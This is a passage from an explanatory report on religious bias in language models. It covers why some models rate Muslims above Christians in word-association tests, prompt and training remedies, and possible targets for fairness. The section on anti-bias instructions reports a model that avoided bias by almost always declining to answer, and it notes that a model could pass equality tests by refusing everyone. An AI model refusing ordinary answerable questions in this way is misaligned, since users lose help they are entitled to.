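Mistral's results are hard to explain by extra caution about Muslims. Mistral hardly ever refused, whatever the religion, yet it produced the same reversal as Llama 3. If caution caused the reversal, it should be clearer in Llama 3. But refusals are only one sign of caution, and Mistral's developers could have trained it on polite text about Muslims without teaching it to refuse.

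### Other groups in the same study

Abramski and colleagues base their suggestion partly on sexual orientation. People showed almost no preference among "straight", "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", so there was little bias to correct, and the models could have developed a new bias in favour of gay and lesbian people.

But Llama 3 rated "bisexual" more negatively, and developers have no obvious reason to favor gay people over bisexual people. The scoring could have caused this, because a label can score lower when another label gets more of the pleasant words. "Straight" is also a poor label for a comparison because it has other meanings, as in "a straight line" or "a straight answer". The result for sexual orientation therefore has the same weaknesses as the result for religion.

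Among ethnicities, people rated "european" highest and none of the models did, which could be a sign of correction, but all the models still rated "african" low. Perhaps developers paid more attention to "Black" and "African American", the usual terms in American debates about prejudice. Models may also associate "African" with words about poverty and disease that have little to do with how they treat Black people.

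### The dialect study

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) shows how training can change a model's response to a label without removing the underlying prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, then asked the models about the writer. The prompts did not mention race.

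Newer models described African Americans in mostly positive terms when prompts named the group, but much more negatively when the only clue was dialect. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had improved the models' descriptions of the group when it was named, but not their responses to its dialect.

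Abramski and colleagues used religious labels as cues, and this kind of training should have the most effect on how models respond to labels. The tests of InstructGPT are consistent with this, since the model wrote violent text about people with common Muslim names more often than about "Muslims". Over-correction could also help explain why the Word Association Test did not find a reversal, because that test mixes "Muslim" with terms such as "Koran" and "mosque", which post-training may have affected less.

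The dialect study is evidence that training can improve a model's response to a label, but not that training usually over-corrects, since a model can describe African Americans positively without rating them above white people. A useful test would build association networks around "mosque", "imam" and common Muslim names, and around their Christian equivalents. If training has over-corrected, "muslim" should rate further above "christian" than the other Muslim terms rate above their counterparts.

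### Replies that read like definitions

A model could score "muslim" highly without any special training about Muslims if it replied with words typical of a dictionary entry, such as "prayer", "mosque" and "faith". People might give those replies too, but add words they remember from the news.

A British poll gives an idea of the human replies. In 2015, the polling company YouGov asked about 6,600 people for the three words they associated with "Muslim". Bartlett (2015) lists the most common ones, which fall roughly into three groups:

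| Kind of reply | Most common examples | Combined percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Religious terms | Faith (11%), mosque (9%), Koran (8%), religious (8%) | 75 |
| Hostile terms | Terrorism (12%), extremism (5%), misogyny (5%), fanatic (4%) | 31 |
| Other | Peace (4%), strict (3%), family (2%), misunderstood (2%) | 15 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because each person could give three words. "Terrorism" was the most common single answer, but religious terms as a whole outnumbered hostile ones by more than two to one, and the replies that weren't hostile were mostly descriptive.

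Removing the hostile words could by itself raise the valence of "muslim" considerably. Suppose the 31 hostile words among the 121 British replies have a valence of 0.1 and the other 90 have a valence of 0.6. The average would be (31 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.6) ÷ 121, or 0.47. Without the hostile words, it would rise to 0.6 with no positive words added.

The same change would raise the average for "christian" less if people give fewer hostile replies to that label. With five hostile replies in every 100, the average would rise only from 0.575 to 0.6, level with "muslim". For "muslim" to score higher, the ordinary vocabulary of Islam would have to be more pleasant than that of Christianity. This is possible, given Christian words such as "sin" and "crucifixion", but researchers would need to compare the two vocabularies.

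Abramski and colleagues may have encouraged this style with their prompt, because they asked for very short answers and did not invite a personal memory or an opinion. Post-training may also encourage it, because it includes many examples of calm, informative answers.

Haiku's results are evidence against this explanation. Its replies were the most repetitive of the three models' and mostly matched common human associations, as one would expect from a model that sticks to definitions. If that style were enough to cause a reversal, Haiku would probably have shown one. But there is little data on Haiku, and its usual reply to "muslim" might not be a definition.

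This could be checked quickly, because the models' replies are public and at most 1,800 of them are to "muslim" or "christian" (100 sets of three replies to each label from each of three models). Researchers could sort these, and the human replies, into religious terms, hostile terms, compliments and other words. If "muslim" rated higher in the models mainly because of words such as "prayer", calling the result a preference for Muslims would be misleading. Many replies such as "kind" or "peaceful" would point to over-correction instead.

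Another check would be to change the instructions, for example by asking a model for the first feelings that come to mind or for the words most people would say. If the model rated Muslims above Christians only under the original instructions, the reversal would probably be a matter of style.

### The measurement

The reversal could also come from the scoring. "Muslim" and "christian" both had positive scores in Mistral and Llama 3, so the reversal depends on which slope was steeper. The earlier worked examples showed that a slope can change because activation is more evenly spread or because a third label has lost some of its pleasant words.

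The second possibility is plausible because the scores for "buddhist" are lower in all three models. The models' associations with Buddhism might have changed more than their associations with Islam.

A finding by Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023) may explain such a change. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* reports that they found language models draw disproportionately on Judaism, Christianity and Islam when responding to moral dilemmas. If models also link moral words more closely with these religions, "buddhist" would fall relative to the labels for all three. This would not by itself favour Islam over Christianity, but the competition between labels could affect the two differently.

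Two different models showed the reversal, and both ways of normalizing the data gave similar patterns. This is the main evidence that the reversal isn't purely an accident of scoring, but it is limited. Both models received the same prompt and cue words, and the valence of their replies came from the same list of ratings, so a flaw in any of these could have affected both.

This explanation deserves about as much weight as over-correction because it relies only on known features of the method, while over-correction relies on a training effect that nobody has observed in these models. It would also be easier to check, by using two labels instead of five, correlations instead of slopes, and several words for each religion. If the reversal still appeared in all three checks, it would be much harder to dismiss, and over-correction would become the leading explanation.

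### Favourable training text

Language models' training data includes encyclopedias, religious writing and text in many languages as well as news, so it might present Islam in more favourable contexts than most people in Britain or the US see. If so, pretrained models should already rate "muslim" above "christian", and the training text should be more favourable to Islam than to Christianity.

The English Wikipedia does not fit this prediction. *Jewish, Christian and Islamic in the English Wikipedia* (Mohamed, Heidelberg Journal of Religions on the Internet, 2016) used about 54 million words from paragraphs in the 2013 edition that mentioned these religions. It identified the 200 nouns most closely tied to each religious adjective, counting "Islamic" and "Muslim" as one.

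Most of the nouns were neutral. The nouns closest to Islam included "republic", "community" and "law", and those closest to Christianity included "church", "denomination" and "faith". But Islam had significantly stronger links with negative nouns than Christianity or Judaism did, while the links with positive nouns did not differ significantly.

| Noun | Link with "Islamic" or "Muslim" | Link with "Christian" |
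|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 8.54 | 2.48 |
| Terrorism | 7.70 | 4.57 |
| Extremism | 7.11 | 1.85 |
| Militia | 4.66 | 4.56 |
| Lobby | 1.06 | 3.28 |

Each extra point on this scale doubles the strength of a link. The link with terrorism was therefore almost nine times as strong for Islam as for Christianity (2 to the power of 3.13).

The study may exaggerate the problem for the word "muslim" because it combines that adjective with "islamic", so the set phrase "Islamic terrorism" counts toward both. Mohamed alone also decided which nouns were negative, and some of them, such as "conquest", often describe medieval history. Still, the results don't suggest that training on Wikipedia would make a model prefer Islam.

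News text is no more likely to explain why a model would rate Muslims higher. In *Terrorists, fanatics, and extremists*, Stollznow examined 9.87 billion words from online newspapers and magazines published between 2010 and 2020 and found that "Islam" and "Muslim" often appeared with words such as "radical", "extremist" and "violent". Mohamed cites an earlier study of British newspapers in which Baker and colleagues found "extremist", "fanatic" and "terrorist" among the 23 nouns most closely tied to "Muslim".

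Such text can produce a bias against Muslims, as older models show. *UnQovering Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions* (2020) describes tests of five question-answering models, including versions of BERT, whose pretraining text was mostly books and Wikipedia. The questions did not contain enough information to answer, so a model's choice showed which group it associated with bad things. "Muslim" was the most negative religious label, and the results were largely consistent across models. The effect was small, at most 0.03 on the study's scale, but in the opposite direction from the reversal.

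Religious writing might be more favourable, but none of these studies measured it. Text in other languages is also largely unexplored. In the simulated debates by Demidova and colleagues, switching to Arabic did not give Islam the advantage. But a debate is a very different task from word association, so giving models the same cue words in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish would be a useful test.

Newer training data could differ from the text in these studies, because web pages collected since 2023 include many that chatbots wrote. A new model can therefore pick up the effects of another model's post-training during its own pretraining. If a pretrained model rates Muslims above Christians, the cause could still be over-correction in an earlier model.

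Researchers could study this with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They could measure how positive or negative the words around "muslim" and "christian" are in the data, then run the association test after pretraining and again after post-training. Mistral and Meta have not released the full training data for their models, so the same study isn't possible for the two models that showed the reversal.

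### The human sample

The reversal could disappear if the models were compared with a different group of people. If the human network came from Muslims' replies, Haiku might be the exception instead of Mistral and Llama 3. The reversal could also disappear with a new survey, if people's associations with "muslim" have improved since the human data were collected. The collection period includes the year of YouGov's poll.

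A better human sample would improve the comparison, but we would still need the other explanations, because the models' scores depend on the human replies only for the ratings of how pleasant each word is. Even if a new sample also put "muslim" first, that wouldn't explain how the models came to do so, given the text they learned from.

### Why models differ, and why Haiku might not reverse

Developers choose different training data, reward models and instructions for raters, and these choices could easily matter more than anything language models have in common. Models also disagreed widely about which faiths to encourage in the study of religious conversion by Israelsen and colleagues.

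Some of the differences may begin in pretraining. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied were built on Llama and Gemma models, and which of the two a reward model was built on affected its scores even after the researchers adjusted for its performance. Post-training builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so the same correction could leave one model short of neutral and take another past it.

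*With a Grain of SALT* (2024) gives some support to the idea that Llama models are relatively unfavourable towards Christianity. It compares the text that models produced for different religious groups in tasks such as debates. Text for atheists tended to come out best, and text for Christians and Hindus worst. A small Llama 3.2 model strongly favoured Jews over Christians, which was one of the most lopsided results. Results for Muslims varied with the model and the task. Training that protected minorities in general would not explain the poor results for Hindus, who are a minority in Western countries.

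Haiku apparently puts "christian" first, which fits the results for other Claude models. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1 both favoured Christianity on the Word Association Test when they answered without reasoning, while most Llama models were close to neutral. Something in Anthropic's training may therefore preserve the usual Western order. If so, that counts against simple over-correction as an explanation, because Anthropic was training models against harmful replies by 2022 and would seem as likely as Mistral to over-correct. Outsiders can't compare Haiku before and after post-training because Anthropic has not released the pretrained version.

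Haiku may also have kept "christian" above "muslim" because it gave so few different replies. If the pleasant words that lifted "muslim" in Mistral and Llama 3 were mostly rare ones, Haiku would not have produced them. Researchers could test this by keeping only the seven most common replies to each cue word in the Mistral and Llama 3 data and rebuilding the networks. If "christian" then moved back above "muslim", the difference between Haiku and the other two models would come more from the variety of their replies than from their attitudes to religion.

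## What has reduced the bias, and what should the target be?

Researchers have reduced models' bias against Muslims by changing prompts and training models further, but they have seldom checked whether these methods overcorrected or changed how models treated other faiths. The most impressive published figure, a reduction of 87.7%, combines nine kinds of bias and does not measure bias against Muslims separately. The right target depends on the task. In decisions about jobs, loans or housing, a model should treat people who differ only in religion the same way. When someone asks about a religion, accuracy matters more than being equally positive about every faith.

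### Compliments before the prompt

Abid and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the violence in GPT-3's completions about Muslims. The most reliable method they found was to put a compliment before the prompt, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". When they tried 50 positive adjectives in 500 prompts, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. In another 120 prompts with the six adjectives that had worked best, it fell to 20%.

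The second round matters because the first tested each adjective with only about ten prompts, so some would have looked effective by luck. Abid and colleagues point out that 20% is still higher than the 13% to 15% for Christians. But the margin of error on the 20% is about seven percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. If Stanford HAI's figure of 20% for Christians is right, there is no gap. The rates for Jews, Buddhists and atheists, which were under 10%, are more clearly below 20%.

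The experiment did not test "Christians are hard-working", so it did not compare the two groups under the same prompt. A compliment might reduce violence in completions about any group, in which case Muslims would still fare worse than Christians. The experiment also counted violent completions rather than measuring warmth, so it couldn't show whether the model had moved past neutral to favoring Muslims.

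The adjectives seem to have worked mostly by changing the subject of the stories. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "luxurious" led to stories about expensive meals and drinks. In one published example, two Muslims rob a bank and point guns at people, but the text contains none of the keywords Abid and colleagues used to identify violence. So the real reduction may have been smaller than the measured one.

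### What the 87.7% figure measures

Asseri, Abdelaziz and Al-Wabil (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims*, reviewed eight studies of ways to reduce bias through prompts. With cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country would, the model's answers moved closer to those of real survey respondents for 71% to 81% of countries. The abstract describes this as a 71% to 81% improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how far the answers moved.

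The other is the 87.7% reduction, the largest in the review, from *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper used questions from all nine main categories of the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), the multiple-choice test about who did what. These categories include age, disability and nationality, but the review describes the data as the religion questions alone. Bias against Muslims could therefore have fallen by much more or much less than 87.7%.

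In their method, one copy of the model replaces the group labels with symbols, and a second copy answers the question without seeing the labels. In the question about a Muslim man and a Jewish man whom the police suspect of a shooting, the second copy would read about X and Y, so it couldn't rely on a stereotype about either religion. An optional step adds the groups back with balancing compliments, such as "knowledgeable" for a cashier and "friendly" for a lawyer.

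Hiding the labels reduced the bias most. A reduction of 87.7% would take the bias score of Llama 3 8B from 0.138 to about 0.017, where 0 is neutral. Accuracy fell by at most 6.8%. Adding compliments without balancing them made the bias worse, probably because it widened the difference between the groups. The remedy for GPT-3 praised only Muslims, so it could carry the same risk.

Hiding a person's religion from a model makes sense when religion should not affect the answer. A company could do this before asking a model to compare job applicants, although it would also have to hide names and details such as volunteering at a mosque. Hiding religion would be useless for someone who wants help preparing for Ramadan or deciding whether to become a Catholic.

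### Instructions not to be biased

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Xu and colleagues tested five such instructions from earlier studies. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with accuracy measured on questions that contain enough information to answer:

| Instruction | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 86.3% |
| The one that reduced bias least | 0.093 | 83.9% |
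| A stronger one | 0.028 | 63.7% |
| The one that reduced bias most | 0.019 | 4.2% |

With the last instruction, the model got almost every question wrong, presumably because it kept replying that it couldn't tell. A model that always answers this way will show little bias, but it won't be very useful. A developer who looked only at the bias scores would have chosen this instruction, even though it was the worst of them.

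Some of the remedies also pushed scores past neutral. Xu and colleagues used a second benchmark, StereoSet, in which a model can choose an option that fits a stereotype or one that contradicts it. A score of 50 means it chooses each equally often. When GPT-3.5 had to pick the next sentence of a text, it scored 53.3 without any remedy and 42.7 with one of the anti-bias instructions, which left it further from neutral than before. Hiding the labels brought the score to 46.3, also past neutral.

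Xu and colleagues consider the results of this task somewhat inconclusive, because both models they tested started so close to 50. In another task, where GPT-3.5 had to fill in a blank, it scored 70.1 without a remedy, and the instruction that overshot in the first task reduced this only to 61.5, still above 50. A developer therefore can't assume that the same correction will suit every task.

These scores combine gender, profession, race and religion, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5 became biased in favour of Muslims. They do show that a correction can produce the opposite bias, as Abramski and colleagues suspect happened in the training of Mistral and Llama 3. Confirming that suspicion would require testing the training rather than prompting the models.

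### Training

The largest reduction in violent text about Muslims came from training. After OpenAI retrained GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, Hemmatian and Varshney found few violent completions about "Muslims" and none with the Christian and Hindu labels, so the retraining hadn't moved the problem to either of those groups. But much of the bias came back when they used names instead of these labels. Like the earlier experiment, their experiment also could not detect unusual warmth towards Muslims.

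Smaller training experiments have been less successful with religion. A review by Asseri and colleagues describes a 2023 study in which Xie and Lukasiewicz trained a small part of a model on text where they had swapped the words for different groups. A model trained on the same sentence about a church and about a mosque should learn to treat the two more alike. The method worked for gender. For religion, the review's table reports a reduction in bias, while its text describes the results as mixed and often ineffective. Both could be true if one version of the method worked and others did not.

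The results were poorer partly because the lists of religious words were shorter and less reliable than those for gender. This may be hard to fix. "He" and "she" can be swapped in most sentences, but "imam" and "priest" are not exact equivalents, and a sentence about Sunday Mass becomes false if the setting is changed to a mosque. Training a model to ignore every difference between religions would therefore teach it some errors.

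Letting a model reason before it answers has the best evidence of any remedy for bringing the model close to neutral without overcorrecting. In Apsel and Jones's test, reasoning removed Claude Opus 4.1's clear preference for Christianity without creating a strong preference for Islam, which their scale could have detected. Other remedies need the same kind of test, with separate results for each faith and with names as well as religious labels.

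### Four targets and one flat

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot which of two people should get a flat. They have the same income and equally good references, but one volunteers at a mosque and the other at a church. Three invented models respond differently:

| Model | Valence of the two labels | Advice to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Christian" higher, as in the Western human data | Choose the church volunteer |
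| B | Equal | Run an extra background check on the mosque volunteer |
| C | "Christian" higher, as in the Western human data | Either would be a good tenant |

Model A matches human associations and discriminates. Model B has equal valence but still discriminates, perhaps because it associates mosques with terrorism but has enough pleasant associations with Muslims to balance the average. Model C treats the two applicants equally even though its associations are unequal. Whenever people prefer one group, a model can't both match the human data and have equal valence. It could give equal treatment with or without either property.

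If the landlord then asks whether the tenants' religions might affect when they are at home, the answers should differ, because identical answers would be less accurate. A practising Muslim might get up before dawn to eat during Ramadan, and a churchgoer might be out on Sunday mornings.

**Matching human associations** is a sensible target for a model that simulates survey respondents or recognizes insults in social media posts, because both tasks depend on what people associate with Muslims. It is a poor target for a model that gives advice, because American Christians and American Muslims would set opposite standards and a developer would have to choose between them. Even if everyone shared a prejudice, that would not be a good reason for a chatbot to act on it.

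A developer can aim for **equal valence** without predicting how people will use a model. A bias in the model's basic associations could affect thousands of tasks that nobody has tested, so removing it early seems prudent. But somebody would have to decide which groups should be equal, and that is hard. Few people would want "extremist" to have the same valence as "quaker". A developer could also achieve equal valence by making the model's replies blander or more flattering, without changing its decisions.

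**Equal treatment of matched users** concerns what happens to people, and researchers can test it by changing only the user's religion. It is the best of the four targets for jobs, loans and housing. It works less well when religion is relevant, as when a Muslim wants to avoid paying interest. A model can also pass the test by treating everyone equally badly, for example by refusing to help anyone. Developers would need to test many tasks, because passing on one is only weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

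A target of **accuracy** about each faith's teachings and record allows for real differences between religions. A model can explain the Islamic rules on interest without inventing a Christian equivalent. The main weakness is that an answer can be accurate but still unfair, for example if it describes Christianity through its hospitals and Islam through its conquests. Asking the same question about several faiths and counting how often the answers mention wars or charities would catch some of this unfairness. Believers also disagree about what their own religion teaches, so an answer that satisfies a Sunni user may be wrong for a Shia one.

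None of the four targets settles when a model should mention religion. The researchers who found that chatbots rarely do so propose calibration, according to Axios. A calibrated model would recognize when religious or spiritual resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. This is a reasonable addition, but it should be combined with one of the other targets, because a well-calibrated model could still recommend a priest to everyone, whatever their religion.

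### What people ask ChatGPT about religion

The way people use chatbots makes accuracy especially important. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) describes an OpenAI analysis covering September 2025 to September 2026. Of about 70 million religious requests a week, 22 million were about studying religious texts and 16 million were about understanding practices and holidays. Another group, about as large as the second, concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The first two groups made up more than half of the requests, and for them a wrong answer is probably a bigger risk than an unfriendly one.

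Requests about Islam (45% of the total) rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity (34%) rose around Easter. This suggests that many users were asking about their own religion, so Muslims may be most affected by a chatbot's mistakes about Islam. If one in a thousand answers about Islam contained a serious error, that would be about 31,500 answers a week.

Hinduism made up 4%, Judaism 2% and Buddhism 1%. The other 14%, almost ten million requests a week, covered other religions and anything OpenAI did not assign to one faith. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asks how the company recognizes requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. Requests about the larger religions are also somewhat hard to classify, because a question about fasting or forgiveness could belong to several of them.

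### Developers' rules

A developer's published rules could show which target it has chosen, and whether it wants its models to say so little about religion. OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* reports that the researchers who measured how little models mention religion do not treat it as evidence of hostility, but think it is fair to ask whether it is intentional. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether it is deliberate or a side effect of training.

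According to The Christian Post, OpenAI's analysis of religious requests includes the principles that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth" or replace spiritual guidance, and that it should strengthen human relationships and institutions. The first principle would stop a chatbot from telling users which religion is true. But it wouldn't obviously prevent the unequal advice in the conversion study, because a model can encourage people to become Catholics, and discourage Catholics from leaving, without saying that Catholicism is true.

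A more useful rule would be specific enough to test. For example, it could require a model to encourage a Muslim drawn to Christianity and a Christian drawn to Islam equally, unless the answer states a relevant difference, such as a legal danger where the user lives.

A presentation to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) lists broader aims for AI, including supporting people in their religious identity, amplifying the good in religion and representing religion fairly to non-religious people. Some of these would conflict, since amplifying the good could mean leaving out abuses that a fair account would include. A model that supported everyone's existing identity would urge Muslims to stay Muslim and Christians to stay Christian. This would treat both groups equally but would not help a person with good reasons to leave their religion.

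### Do people absorb a model's bias?

A biased chatbot could do more harm if its users carried the bias into later decisions made without the chatbot. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found this carry-over in a simulated medical task. Participants judged whether images of tissue, made up of dark and light cells, showed an invented disease. The correct answer depended only on which colour was more common.

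In the first experiment, 85 psychology students classified 60 samples with recommendations from a fictitious AI, and 84 did so without them. The recommendations were right for 50 samples but wrong for the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten samples, compared with 0.69 among students who didn't. Errors were about three times as common with the recommendations, though most answers were still correct. Students who thought the AI was more accurate tended to make more of these errors.

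The second experiment tested whether the effect lasted once the recommendations stopped. One group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while a comparison group never had help. People who had used the AI kept making the same errors the AI had made.

The experiment shows that people can learn a consistent error from a machine, but it is only indirect evidence about religion. Participants had no opinions about the invented disease, whereas most adults already have views about Christians and Muslims and may resist being told something different. The AI's error was also perfectly regular, while a chatbot that slightly favours one faith will often give balanced answers. The unaided samples came in the same experiment as the assisted ones, so the results don't show whether the effect would last for weeks.

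Religious bias might be easier to absorb in one respect, because it is harder to check. Participants could check the AI's answers by looking at the cells, and some still followed it. A person who asks a chatbot whether a job applicant seems trustworthy has nothing so clear to check the answer against.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw 12 faces at a time and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. An AI system trained on their slightly biased answers became more biased than they were, and when new participants saw its judgements, their own bias grew. Bias did not grow this way when people interacted only with other people. The same cycle could occur with religion if people absorbed a chatbot's preference and developers then trained new models on what those people wrote, but this experiment tested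 judgements about emotions, not religious groups.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* builds on the tissue experiments and reports that warnings make people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. It used the same kind of task as those experiments, so it is unclear whether a warning would work for religion.

McCauley's results in Bouaké give some reason to think that religious preferences can shift, since people's scores varied with which five-minute video they had watched. A direct test would have people use a chatbot that subtly favours Christians or Muslims over several sessions. A week later, they would choose between matched applicants of the two faiths without any help. The participants should include Christians, Muslims and people who are neither, because people may absorb a bias towards their own religion much more easily than a bias against it.
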